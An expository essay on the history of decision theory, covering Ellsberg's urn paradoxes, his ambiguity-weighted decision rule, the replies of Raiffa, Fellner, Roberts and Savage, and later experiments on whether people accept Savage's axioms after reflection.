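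Calling expected utility normative did protect it from evidence that people violate its axioms. That was reasonable for someone who thought, like Marschak, that the axioms extend logic. But Savage defended the axioms on the ground that people would accept them on reflection, and Ellsberg reported that some of his colleagues, after careful reconsideration, stood by choices that violated them. An economist who accepted the norm for Savage's reason could not dismiss those results as merely descriptive.

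## Ellsberg's urns and the idea of ambiguity

Ellsberg was still in his twenties when he put his questions to these colleagues. He had studied economics at Harvard and served as a Marine officer before joining RAND as a strategic analyst in 1959. According to Moscati and Zappia's *Between Worlds* (2024), he worked there on deterrence and then on the uncertainties in the chain of command for using nuclear weapons. He also advised the Defense Department and was writing a doctoral thesis for Harvard. He is best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971.

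In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg questioned whether a rational person treats every uncertainty as if she knew the odds. The article appeared in an economics journal in November 1961, and Ellsberg also issued it as a RAND paper that year.

### Two urns

Urn I holds 100 balls, each of them red or black, and nobody tells you how many there are of each colour. Urn II holds exactly 50 red balls and 50 black ones. You draw one ball at random from one of the urns after placing one of these bets:

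| Bet | Contents of the urn | If the ball is red | If the ball is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red from Urn I | Unknown mix | $100 | 0 |
| Black from Urn I | Unknown mix | 0 | $100 |
| Red from Urn II | 50 red, 50 black | $100 | 0 |
| Black from Urn II | 50 red, 50 black | 0 | $100 |

With either urn, most people did not mind which colour they bet on. But when Ellsberg asked them to choose between the urns, most preferred Urn II to Urn I, whether they were betting on red or on black. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours.

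Savage inferred probabilities from bets, as in his example of the brown and white eggs. By his method, someone in the majority thinks red and black are each more probable in Urn II than in Urn I. But the probabilities of red and black add up to 1 in each urn, so they cannot both be higher in Urn II, and no probabilities fit her choices.

Knight had imagined almost the same comparison in 1921. Although he drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty, he thought that a man who did not know the proportions would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Most of Ellsberg's respondents did not bet this way. They still preferred Urn II in a hypothetical case where they had already drawn a small sample from Urn I and found equal numbers of red and black, although they were slightly less reluctant to use Urn I.

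To find out which axioms fail, Ellsberg supposed that someone marks each ball with the number of its urn and tips all 200 into one. A simplified version of his argument concerns a woman with the majority's preferences:

- She prefers a prize on "red II" to a prize on "red I". Neither bet pays on "black II". If the organizer adds a prize on "black II" to both bets, the sure-thing principle requires her to keep her preference. She must therefore prefer a prize on any ball marked II to a prize on "red I or black II".
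- She prefers a prize on "black II" to a prize on "black I". Neither bet pays on "red I", so the organizer can add a prize there in the same way. She must then prefer a prize on "red I or black II" to a prize on any ball marked I.
- If her preferences are transitive, she prefers a prize on any ball marked II to a prize on any ball marked I.

But the urn contains exactly 100 balls of each kind, so she has no reason to prefer either bet. If she thinks they are equally good, she violates either the sure-thing principle or the assumption that her preferences form an order.

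### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's second example tests the sure-thing principle alone. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You choose between the first two bets below, and then separately between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
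| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often preferred red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. This is the Ellsberg pattern.

Let r, b and y be the probabilities of drawing a red, black and yellow ball. Every bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing, so a person who maximizes expected utility picks the bet that is more likely to win. Preferring red to black implies r > b. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The argument does not use the fact that 30 of the balls are red, so it also applies to someone who doubts what the organizer tells her.

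Bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay 100 dollars if it is yellow. The two choices are otherwise the same. Under the sure-thing principle, a payment that both bets in a choice share cannot affect the preference between them, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

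Hagen's objection to Savage's table of tickets does not work here, because Ellsberg defined his bets by the colour of the ball, not by their chances of winning.

### Looking for people who fail Savage's test on purpose

Savage's test for his postulates was whether a person who considers them carefully wants to obey them. Ellsberg accepted this test and looked for situations in which reasonable people would not want to. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, explains that Ellsberg restricted himself to deliberate decisions so that nobody could dismiss his examples as a descriptive anomaly in an otherwise sound norm, as had happened with Allais's.

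Ellsberg described the urns, asked people for their preferences, pointed out the conflict with the axioms and invited them to reconsider. He later used the term "deliberate violators" for those who understood the conflict and kept their choices. He presented the urns as hypothetical experiments, and joked that in real life a subject would turn out to have a favourite colour that spoiled the results. Savage had also asked his readers what they would do in imaginary cases, so he had little ground to object to the method.

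Ellsberg said one could conclude from deliberate violations that the postulates are unacceptable as norms in those situations, or that they fail to predict what people choose after reflection. He said he was more interested in the prediction, and that Savage was no doubt more interested in the norm. But the two conclusions are hard to separate on Savage's account of norms, because a postulate does not bind people who reject it after reflection.

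### Whom he asked and what they answered

Ellsberg tried his examples on seminar audiences at Harvard, Chicago, Yale, Northwestern and RAND, which included some of the theory's best-known supporters. Samuelson, the economist Gérard Debreu and the statistician Robert Schlaifer kept to the axioms or said they would. When in doubt, people in this group tended to treat the unknown colours as equally likely. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, was inclined to violate the axioms but felt guilty and analysed the problem further.

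Marschak and Dalkey violated the axioms "cheerfully, even with gusto". Both must have understood what they were rejecting, since Marschak had defended expected utility as a norm and Dalkey had analysed its axioms. Others also kept their choices, but were sad that these conflicted with the axioms. Ellsberg counted himself among the violators.

Ellsberg also counted Savage, "when last tested by me", among the deliberate violators, and added that he had been reluctant to try him again. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, reports that Ellsberg recalled showing Savage the examples in February 1958. Zappia searched Savage's letters and found that he never denied being a deliberate violator in this case, even privately to de Finetti. With Allais's choices, by contrast, Savage had announced that he had corrected an error.

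This evidence has limits. Ellsberg wrote that he was judging from a large number of responses "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He gave no counts, so nobody can tell what proportion of his respondents violated the axioms or how many changed their minds. The money was imaginary. Respondents who knew one another's views may have wanted to seem consistent or enjoyed being provocative. Ellsberg, who violated the axioms himself, also decided whether a person had reflected enough.

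These defects matter a great deal for estimating how common the pattern is. They matter less for testing the claim that careful thought leads everyone to accept the postulates, because a few well-informed people who reject them are enough to refute it. Those people may still be wrong, and Raiffa soon devised an argument with a coin meant to persuade them to accept the postulates.

### What Ellsberg meant by ambiguity

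Ellsberg asked the violators what they were doing. Their answers suggested that they cared about how good the prizes were, how likely each colour was, and the quality of their information about those likelihoods. Ellsberg called this last quality the information's ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information, and affects how confident a person is in an estimate.

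The three-colour urn falls between known odds and complete ignorance. A person knows that red has a probability of one third, but black could have any probability from 0 to two thirds. If she suspects that the organizer put in very few black balls to trick her, she can lower her estimate for black and raise her estimate for yellow. But she may also doubt that she knows enough to make a good estimate, and this doubt gives her no reason to favour either colour. Savage had admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that neither his theory nor any other he knew made this notion precise.

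Ambiguity can be high even with plenty of information, if the sources conflict or seem unreliable. Ellsberg's thesis gives the example of a panel advising the President on the Soviet Union's weapons, in which every expert offers a precise probability distribution and no two agree. In the article, he expected ambiguity to be high for the results of research and development, the performance of a new President and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

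He also described an American who has never heard of cricket. If a coin decides which team bats first, this person can bet on the coin as Savage recommends, because he knows the odds. Ellsberg would not be surprised if the same person violated the axioms when forced to bet heavily on which team would win.

Some people preferred the more ambiguous bets, choosing black over red and then red or yellow over black or yellow. These choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Theorists now usually discuss Ellsberg's examples as evidence of "ambiguity aversion", but he wrote in 2011 that he had never thought of his subject this way, and that he considered seeking ambiguity no less reasonable than avoiding it.

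### A rule that mixes the best estimate with the worst case

Ellsberg wanted to show that the violators were not choosing at random, but the existing rules for choice under complete ignorance did not explain their behaviour. One rule, which Wald had used, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is to average each option's best and worst outcomes. Every bet on the three-colour urn pays 100 dollars at best and nothing at worst, so either rule would leave a person indifferent among all four.

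Ellsberg adapted a rule that the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann had published in 1952. A person forms a best estimate of the probabilities, but she also keeps in mind a set of other distributions that she cannot confidently rule out. For each bet she works out two numbers. One, est, is its expected utility under her best estimate. The other, min, is the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in the set. She combines them using her confidence ρ in the estimate, a number between 0 and 1:

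index = ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min

She then chooses the bet with the highest index.

Suppose 100 dollars has a utility of 6 and nothing has a utility of 0. Her best estimate is one third for each colour, but she considers every mix of black and yellow possible. Her confidence in the estimate is 1/4. The last column shows what happens if a sample from the urn raises her confidence to 3/4.

| Bet | est | min | Index if ρ = 1/4 | Index if ρ = 3/4 |
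|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A bet on black has an expected utility of ⅓ × 6 = 2 under her best estimate and 0 if the urn contains no black balls, so its index is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5. The worst case for red or yellow is an urn without yellow balls, where only the red ones win, so its index is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5. She therefore prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. The rule produces this Ellsberg pattern whenever her confidence is below 1. With full confidence, she maximizes expected utility.

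One can also describe her as shifting her probabilities towards the worst case. If she bets on black, she gives black a weight of 1/12. If she bets on red or yellow, so that a black ball would lose, she gives black a weight of 7/12. These weights cannot be beliefs about the urn, because they change with the bet. Ellsberg called such a person conservative, not pessimistic. She chooses as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than she believes it is.

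The rule allows her to weigh a better estimate against a safer worst case. Many respondents still preferred red after Ellsberg removed one red ball from the urn, although their best estimate now slightly favoured the other colours. Under the rule, the number of red balls at which a person switches to black reveals her confidence. Someone with a confidence of 1/4 keeps betting on red as long as there are at least eight red balls, even though she estimates that 30 are black. That seems extreme, but Ellsberg chose 1/4 only for illustration.

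A defender of Savage will object that this person counts the bad possibilities twice, because her best estimate already allows for them. Ellsberg's conservative person replies that she has little confidence in the estimate. She would rely on it if she were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how badly she might do. Ellsberg pointed out that the rule does not lead to circular preferences or to choosing an option that is plainly worse than another, and that there was no obvious reason to think it would do worse in the long run. The defender therefore needs an argument against the rule beyond its conflict with the sure-thing principle, although Ellsberg's points do not prove that anyone ought to use it.

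The rule also tends to favour familiar courses of action over new ones, because people usually think they know the risks of what they already do. Ellsberg warned that this confidence may be an illusion, and he expected some readers to regard the bias as a defect. He admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts about the violators' reasons. But he found the opposing arguments no more compelling, and refused to call the violators' behaviour irrational.

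### What the thesis changed

Ellsberg submitted his thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, to Harvard in April 1962 and did not publish it until 2001. In it he called Savage's axioms "eminently reasonable" but not "uniquely reasonable".

He also revised his decision rule. The version in the article cannot explain why some people seek ambiguity, because it only ever lowers the value of an ambiguous bet. The thesis adds max, the highest expected utility a bet has under any distribution in the set, and an optimism parameter α between 0 and 1:

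index = ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × [α × max + (1 − α) × min]

In the three-colour example, the maximum is 4 for black and 6 for red or yellow. Someone with a confidence of 1/4 and an optimism α of 3/4 gives black an index of 2.75 against 2 for red, and gives red or yellow 4.75 against 4 for black or yellow. She therefore chooses the ambiguous bet both times. In this example, anyone who is not fully confident seeks ambiguity if α is above one half and avoids it if α is below one half.

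According to Zappia, Ellsberg wanted a norm that he could accept for his own decisions, and thought it had to take account of good possibilities as well as bad ones. He did not say how a person should set either parameter. Zappia compares this to expected utility theory, which does not prescribe the shape of a person's utility curve. But the extra parameter also makes the rule harder to refute, because it fits people who avoid ambiguity, seek it or do neither. Moscati and Zappia suggest that the rule in the 1961 article probably failed to catch on because Ellsberg did not derive it from axioms about preferences. Later theorists found such axioms for similar rules.

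The thesis also replaces single probabilities with intervals. Ellsberg had found that John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) already discussed beliefs that one cannot put into numbers or even compare. Keynes's example was a man about to go for a walk who sees a high barometer but black clouds. He may have no good reason to think rain more or less likely than not.

Ellsberg explained the intervals in terms of bets, drawing on work by the statistician Cedric Smith. De Finetti had assumed that the most a person will pay for a bet is also the least she will sell it for. Ellsberg saw no intuitive reason why the two prices should be equal. Suppose a woman will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is black, and at most 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is not. Her probability for black then lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If she buys both tickets at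 these prices, she spends 80 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. She would face a sure loss only if the two prices added up to more than a dollar, so she can avoid a sure loss without having a single probability for black.

Ellsberg also changed his view of Allais. His 1961 article does not mention Allais, whose 1953 paper he had not yet read, although he must have seen the example in Savage's book. Allais sent him the paper around the end of 1961. Ellsberg wrote in the thesis that he would previously have expected to accept Savage's postulates wherever the probabilities are definite, as they are for an urn with known proportions. "Now I am not so sure," he added, and he came to think that a reasonable person may choose A and D.

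But his own rule does not allow this choice. Allais states the probabilities, so a person who accepts them has only one distribution to consider. The best estimate, the worst case and the best case are the same, and the index equals the expected utility whatever her confidence or optimism. Anyone who follows the rule must choose either A and C or B and D. Ellsberg seems to have noticed this problem, but he did not solve it before he left decision theory to work full time as a military analyst.

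## The first replies to Ellsberg

The journal issue that carried Ellsberg's article also contained an article by William Fellner, an economist at Yale, and Howard Raiffa's comment on both. In 1963 Harry Roberts, one of the young statisticians Savage had gathered at Chicago, published a further criticism. Savage never published a systematic answer, but he discussed Ellsberg's examples in his letters.

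### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa tried versions of the examples on his graduate students in mathematical statistics and his classes at the Harvard Business School, and found the same tendency to violate the axioms. He thought many of them had stopped thinking, and wrote that people often made no effort to reflect when the odds were "cloudy or fuzzy". He offered them an argument in which a person chooses a pair of bets on the three-colour urn, and a fair coin decides which of the two she gets.

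| Mixture | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| M | Bet on red | Bet on black or yellow |
| N | Bet on black | Bet on red or yellow |

Someone with the Ellsberg pattern prefers red to black, so she likes M better if the coin lands heads. She prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, so she likes M better if it lands tails too. She therefore seems to prefer M to N. But the comparison changes if we ask which side of the coin wins for each ball.

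| Mixture | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | $100 on heads | $100 on tails | $100 on tails |
| N | $100 on tails | $100 on heads | $100 on tails |

Whichever ball comes out, each mixture gives her an even chance of winning 100 dollars. She has no reason to prefer either, so Raiffa concluded that her original choices were a mistake.

The argument needs two premises:

- Two options are equally good if they give the same chance of the same prize whatever ball comes out.
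- If a person prefers one bet to a second, and a third to a fourth, she must prefer a coin toss between the first and third to a coin toss between the second and fourth.

Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his thesis, accepted that a coin toss can turn ambiguous bets into one with known odds, but he denied that the value of the mixture depends only on the values of the bets in it. Suppose the urn holds some unknown number *k* of black balls. A bet on black wins with *k* balls out of 90 and a bet on red or yellow wins with the other 90 − *k*. The chance of winning with N is

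½ × *k*/90 + ½ × (90 − *k*)/90 = ½

so the unknown number cancels out. One bet does well exactly when the other does badly.

Ellsberg's decision rule, which mixes a person's best estimate with the worst case, gives the same answer. With a confidence of ¼ and the utilities used earlier, a bet on black is worth 0.5 and a bet on red or yellow 2.5. But N is worth 3, because its expected utility is 3 under every distribution she considers possible, and M is also worth 3. She can therefore prefer each bet in M to its counterpart in N and still find M and N equally good.

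Under Savage's axioms, a mixture cannot be worth more than its most valuable part, because its value is the average of the values of its parts. Raiffa's second premise amounts to applying the independence axiom twice, to bets with unknown odds. A person who rejects the sure-thing principle for such bets has little reason to accept this premise. The argument can still persuade someone who finds the premise more obvious than the principle, but she may instead reject the premise once she sees where it leads.

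Raiffa could reply, as Samuelson replied to Allais, that she will hold only one bet after the toss, and that whichever way the coin lands she would rather hold the one from M. Ellsberg answers with an example about a statistician and the pooled urn of 200 balls, half of them of unknown colour. Two envelopes that look the same contain bets on the unknown balls, one on red and one on black. The statistician might pay 30 dollars for an envelope that somebody hands him and 40 dollars for a bet with known odds. If a fair coin picks the envelope, he might pay 40 dollars for that too. When he opens it and finds the bet on red, he need not pay even ten cents to exchange it for the bet with known odds.

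If he applied Ellsberg's rule afresh to the bet he now held, he would want to exchange it. Ellsberg must therefore have meant the rule to apply to the whole purchase, including the coin toss. Ellsberg also accepted that a person might pay up to ten dollars to choose between the sealed envelopes by coin toss, though he granted that this may seem counterintuitive in ordinary life.

He defended it by considering what he would be willing to predict. Over a long series of bets on red from the known half of the pooled urn, he would give long odds that he would win very nearly a quarter of them. He would do the same for bets on the unknown half if a coin had chosen them, but not for a series of ambiguous bets without the coin. He had no definite opinion about how often he would win those, though he did not expect to lose more often.

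Ellsberg also suggested that statisticians already have this taste, since they like to choose samples at random. Savage had admitted that "Bayesian statistics has no formal reason to recommend randomization at all", and supposed that actual people need it because they are imperfect and have to convince others. Ellsberg agreed that such motives exist, but suspected that many statisticians would prefer a random sample even without them. He had no evidence that distinguished between the two explanations.

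The coin toss also helps only a person who can take either side. In Ellsberg's questions the colour was fixed. Ellsberg noted in the 1961 article that in some of Raiffa's experiments the students could choose both the colour and the urn, so they could toss a coin for the colour and get an even chance with Urn I. Anyone who can do this has no reason to pay more for Urn II. But a patient who wonders whether an operation will succeed cannot toss a coin between its success and its failure, so she still has to decide how much it matters that she has little information.

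According to Zappia, Ellsberg complained in his thesis that Raiffa's restatement suppressed significant information in the original problems. Raiffa reported that students who first violated the axioms stopped when he showed them another way to look at the problem, and he concluded that people need to learn how to deal with uncertainty. His conclusion fits what he reported, but a teacher who presents only the argument for the axioms cannot tell whether his students have understood something or merely followed him.

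### Fellner's slanted probabilities

Fellner independently reached a result like Ellsberg's, using playing cards. He offered people a prize for drawing a card of the colour they named and let them choose between a deck of unknown composition and one whose composition he guaranteed. Most preferred the guaranteed deck.

Fellner argued that people distort their probabilities when they feel unsure of them. Suppose a woman thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown deck, but is unsure of this judgement. She might then bet as if each colour had a chance of, say, 0.4. The two weights add up to 0.8, so they are not probabilities. Fellner called them "slanted", and thought the slant would be larger when the judgement seemed less stable. He expected it above all for unique events, which do not belong to any standard process like drawing cards from a known deck.

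We could not tell from her choices alone whether Fellner or Ellsberg was right about her. Someone who follows Ellsberg's rule, with a best estimate of one half, a worst case of zero and a confidence of 0.8, also values a bet on either colour at 0.4 of the prize. Fellner supposed she has a genuine probability of one half and departs from it when she bets, while Ellsberg thought she may have no single probability and that an interval describes her beliefs better.

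Fellner meant the slant partly as a description of what people do, but he also defended it. He wrote in 1961 that we should not regard such a reaction to uncertainty as irrational, and in May 1962 he told Savage that it seemed arbitrary to claim that a person "is not entitled to this reaction". He defended slanting as permissible and did not claim that anyone ought to do it.

Ellsberg objected that Fellner had not encouraged his subjects to deliberate, so their choices could not count against the axioms as norms. Fellner seems to have answered this objection later. In the same letter to Savage, he said that in recent experiments, which exposed people impartially to both sides of the controversy, "a good many very intelligent individuals" kept their preference. He contrasted this with Raiffa's experience. Zappia quotes no figures from either man on how many people changed their minds.

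Fellner's card test is also more vulnerable to Raiffa's coin-toss argument than Ellsberg's questions are, because Fellner's subjects named the colour themselves. If the deck had only two colours, a subject could have tossed a coin to pick one and had an even chance of winning whatever the deck contained.

### Roberts and the charge of error

Roberts argued that violations of Savage's axioms come from "mistakes or misinterpretations" and would disappear if these were corrected. For example, a respondent might suspect a trick by the organizer or misunderstand what the bets pay.

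Ellsberg replied in the same journal in 1963, in his last academic article on the subject. He said that his original article concerned deliberate violators, who do not regard their choices as errors. Roberts's account may be true of many other people who show the Ellsberg pattern, but it does not apply to deliberate violators.

In the reply Ellsberg also hinted at a view from his thesis, that a theory of probability should start from a person's own judgements of what is likely and only then look at her bets. The mathematician Bernard Koopman and the statistician Irving Good had worked out such theories. An example in the thesis, adapted from the mathematician Émile Borel, shows why this matters for the charge of error. Paul predicts that it will rain tomorrow. He values a prize for rain about as much as the same prize for rolling a 1, 2 or 3 on a die, and a prize for no rain about as much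 as the same prize for rolling a 6.

Someone using Savage's method infers from Paul's first answer that he gives rain a probability of ½ and from his second that he gives it 5/6, so one answer must be a mistake. On Koopman's approach the two answers are consistent, because Paul may think the probability of rain lies somewhere between ½ and 5/6 and back each side only at odds he feels sure of. If asked whether rain is more likely than a 1, 2, 3 or 4 on the die, less likely, or equally likely, he may answer no to all three.

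A coherent description of Paul's opinions does not prove that he bets wisely, so it does not refute Roberts. But it does require a critic to show what Paul has misunderstood. If Roberts concluded that a person is still confused just because she keeps her choices, no behaviour could count against the axioms.

### Savage's letters

Savage had known about Ellsberg's examples since 1958. In March 1962 de Finetti asked him whether he had seen that Ellsberg called him inconsistent. Savage replied that he had read the article and had a long visit from Ellsberg. He found Ellsberg intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject. He thought there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, and found it hard to clear his own head about it.

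Savage was firmer with Fellner, writing in May 1962 that Ellsberg's ideas did not seem to him an improvement on his own theory for normative purposes. Savage was then working out what personal probability implies for everyday statistics, and expected any serious fault in the theory to show up there. He asked his critics to grant that the theory was worth exploring as a first approximation. Later that month Ellsberg sent him the thesis, describing it as "really a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind".

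It did not do so, but Savage made some concessions in other letters that he never made in English in print. Zappia found several:

- In 1961 he told de Finetti that there were serious events, such as total war in the near future, for which he could state a probability only very imprecisely.
- In February 1962 he objected that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness" they were meant to relieve. But he agreed that it was of practical importance to explore what follows from having a whole set of acceptable probabilities.
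- In June 1963 he told Fellner that his own assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though almost the best he could propose. He did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones.
- In April 1964 he wrote to de Finetti that a claim they had made together now seemed "somewhat exaggerated". They had said repeatedly that anyone who does not act on a single set of probabilities exposes himself to unnecessary loss.

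That claim came from a paper de Finetti and Savage had published in Italian in 1962. In the same paper, they also conceded that a group whose members have different opinions has no obvious single probability for an event. They compared such a group to a person with "various souls leaning towards contrasting opinions", who is unsure whether to trust herself or the experts she respects. Ellsberg described much the same difficulty in his thesis, using the example of the President's quarrelling advisers.

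Savage kept his axioms because nobody had given him better ones. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the arbitrary assumption, Savage answered in July 1963 that he hoped he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". Fellner wrote again in August, but neither he nor Ellsberg had alternative axioms to offer. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, connects this demand for better axioms with the Cowles Commission, where Koopmans and others wanted economic theory to rest on postulates that seemed unobjectionable. Savage was also trying to persuade sceptical statisticians to start every analysis from a definite prior probability, and admitting that the prior may be vague would have made this harder.

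Zappia concludes that Savage's refusal came more from caution about method than from rejecting Ellsberg's point. The letters of 1963 support this, but the letter of May 1962 sounds more like a rejection. Savage did not deny that he was a deliberate violator, but this is even weaker evidence, since he may not have thought the charge worth answering.

### What could show the axioms to be wrong

Suppose a woman understands the bets and Raiffa's coin argument but still keeps to the Ellsberg pattern. Roberts would have to look for some remaining misunderstanding. Raiffa could ask which premise she rejects, but if it is the one about mixtures, he could only hope that more practice would change her mind. Fellner would say she is entitled to her preference.

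De Finetti would not count her choice against the theory. He told Ellsberg in August 1962 that his position was essentially Raiffa's, and that he would accept another criterion of rationality only if somebody disproved the existing theory mathematically. Preferences cannot disprove a theorem, so on this view no choice could show that the axioms are the wrong norm. But he added that expected utility "is not a moral law", and that people may have good reasons to depart from it because the formula leaves out much that matters to them.

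By the standard of Savage's book, a person who still refuses to follow the sure-thing principle after careful thought has a reason to abandon or modify it. In his letters, Savage also asked for a rival system of axioms, which is a sensible demand from someone who needs a complete theory for statistics. But a person can know that she rejects the principle for Ellsberg's urn without having a theory of every other choice.

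In 1989, 18 years after Savage died, the economist David Schmeidler published axioms that keep independence only for options that do not hedge each other, meaning that moving from one state of the world to another never raises the payoff of one option and lowers the payoff of another. A bet on black and a bet on red or yellow do hedge each other, so a person can obey Schmeidler's axioms and reject Raiffa's premise about mixtures. Whether Schmeidler's system is the better one that Savage had in mind depends on which of the two sets of axioms people want to obey after thinking about both.

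## Whether people accept the axioms after reflection

Savage and Ellsberg disagreed about whether careful people want to obey the axioms, and both relied mainly on introspection and what their colleagues told them. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have studied the question by asking people to choose, giving them reasons to reconsider, and recording whether they change their choices.

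### Executives and prepared answers

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran one of the first such experiments on business executives and reported it in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (MacCrimmon 1968). Mongin reports 38 executives, while Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, report 35.

For the Allais problem, each executive first made the two choices, which MacCrimmon had rewritten as financial decisions. He then read two prepared answers that supposedly came from people in a similar experiment. In one, the person chose B and D for a reason much like independence, and in the other, the person chose A and D because of the value of certainty. The executive wrote down which answer he preferred and why. After two more rounds of this, MacCrimmon interviewed him to check that he had understood the problem and to ask what he thought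 of the competing reasons.

In the interviews, the executives moved towards independence. This favours Savage, but an interviewer may argue for one side while believing he is only clarifying the problem. MacCrimmon also specified which states of the world led to which prizes, as Savage did with his hundred tickets, and Mongin objects that this changes the meaning of the axiom. The prepared answers left out Savage's own solution of A and C, so the only answer defending the certain sum violated the axiom.

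The executives also faced three problems like Ellsberg's, with bets on chance devices, a stock price or the level of national output. Camerer and Weber report that only 10 percent showed the Ellsberg pattern, and that written arguments for and against it did not change people's choices. But 10 percent of 35 is three or four people, too few to show whether reflection removes the pattern. Almost half did avoid ambiguity when choosing between investments in countries with and without historical frequencies to go by.

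### Two experiments that disagreed

Slovic and Tversky published two experiments in 1974. In the first, they replaced the interview with a second round of choices and stated the options as plain probabilities. Each of the 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. Those who had followed the axiom read an argument like Allais's, and those who had violated it read one like Savage's. In the second round, 17 of the 29 chose A and D.

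This was a majority for Allais, but the 17 may include people who switched to A and D after reading his argument as well as people who kept those choices after reading Savage's. Only the second group resisted the argument for the axiom. The sample was also small and the money imaginary. Even so, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) treats the result as evidence against the idea that the sure-thing principle is a standard people can meet and break only by mistake.

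The second experiment had 39 new subjects, who read both arguments, rated them on a numerical scale, and then chose. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices fitted expected utility. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two results and drew no overall conclusion. One possible explanation is that subjects in the first experiment defended answers they had already committed to, but that does not explain why people in the second experiment tended to rate Allais's argument higher and then choose against it. Whether the second experiment favours Allais or Savage depends on whether the rating or the choice counts as the considered judgement.

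In an experiment also from 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let subjects discuss the problem freely with each other between two rounds of choices, and varied how he displayed the options. According to Mongin, the subjects moved towards expected utility, but a significant proportion kept to the choices that violate it.

### Scoring rules of conduct

In a more ambitious 1979 study, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson gave 19 subjects a range of problems built like Allais's two examples, and then a long list of general rules. Some rules restated the axioms, and others contradicted them, such as a rule of preferring certainty in some circumstances. The subjects rated each rule from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement).

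In the common ratio problems, 3 subjects followed the rules of expected utility entirely, 4 followed them in part, and 12 clearly violated them. The 12 violators rated the rule about certainty notably higher than the rules of expected utility, while the 3 who obeyed rated the rules of expected utility very slightly higher. So the rules subjects rated higher roughly matched their choices.

For problems like A to D, the subjects' choices did not match their ratings of the rules. Ten of the 19 subjects made choices that fitted expected utility entirely, yet on average they rated its rules lower than the rule about certainty. Most rules also got marks above 5, which suggests that the subjects tended to agree with whatever they read. MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that many careful and intelligent people seem to violate some of the axioms "even upon reflection on their choices".

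Mongin regrets that they published only averages, because finding out who violates independence as a matter of principle requires checking whether each person's choices agree with the rules that person endorses. Vincent Eli did this in a 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the subjects he could classify as rational in this sense, more endorsed a rule that favours certainty than one that fits expected utility. Mongin wants someone to repeat the test with a wider set of rules.

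### Repeating the 1974 test with real money

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment online with 147 people and real payments, which averaged about 13 euros. Participants made the two choices among 28 others, then saw the two again with an argument against what they had chosen, and chose a second time. The screen told them that there were no right or wrong answers and that they did not have to follow the economists' advice.

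| First choices | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Chose A and D afterwards | Chose B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it (87 people, who read Allais's case) | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated it (60 people, who read Savage's case) | 32 | 19 | 9 |

After reading an argument, 61 people violated the sure-thing principle, almost exactly as many as before. In the first round, the two kinds of violation were about equally common, as one would expect if many people were choosing carelessly. After the argument, however, 50 people chose A and D, and only 11 chose B and C, a pair nobody had given them an argument for. The letters stand for the options that correspond to Allais's.

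The researchers concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to choosing A and D and only 16 switched the other way. But more people read Allais's argument. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, since 32 of 60 changed their choices to fit it, compared with 31 of 87 for Allais's. Half of those 32 had started with B and C, which is probably easier to give up than A and D. The experiment therefore shows that both arguments persuade many people, but not which is stronger.

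It also had no group that chose twice without reading anything. People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, as Mosteller and Nogee's dice players did, so some of those who switched might have switched anyway.

### Choosing the axioms before the lotteries

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022), subjects first read axioms stated in general terms and selected those they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that gave them a reason to answer honestly. They then chose between lotteries. When a subject's choices conflicted with an axiom she had selected, the experimenters showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, withdraw her support for the axiom, or leave both as they were.

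To test whether people would accept any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control rules that lacked the appeal of the axioms. Sixty percent of subjects selected all six standard axioms, and 64.5 percent selected none of the control rules. Most people could therefore tell the two kinds apart, though over a third accepted at least one rule they had no good reason to want. People who scored higher on a test of understanding were more likely to select independence.

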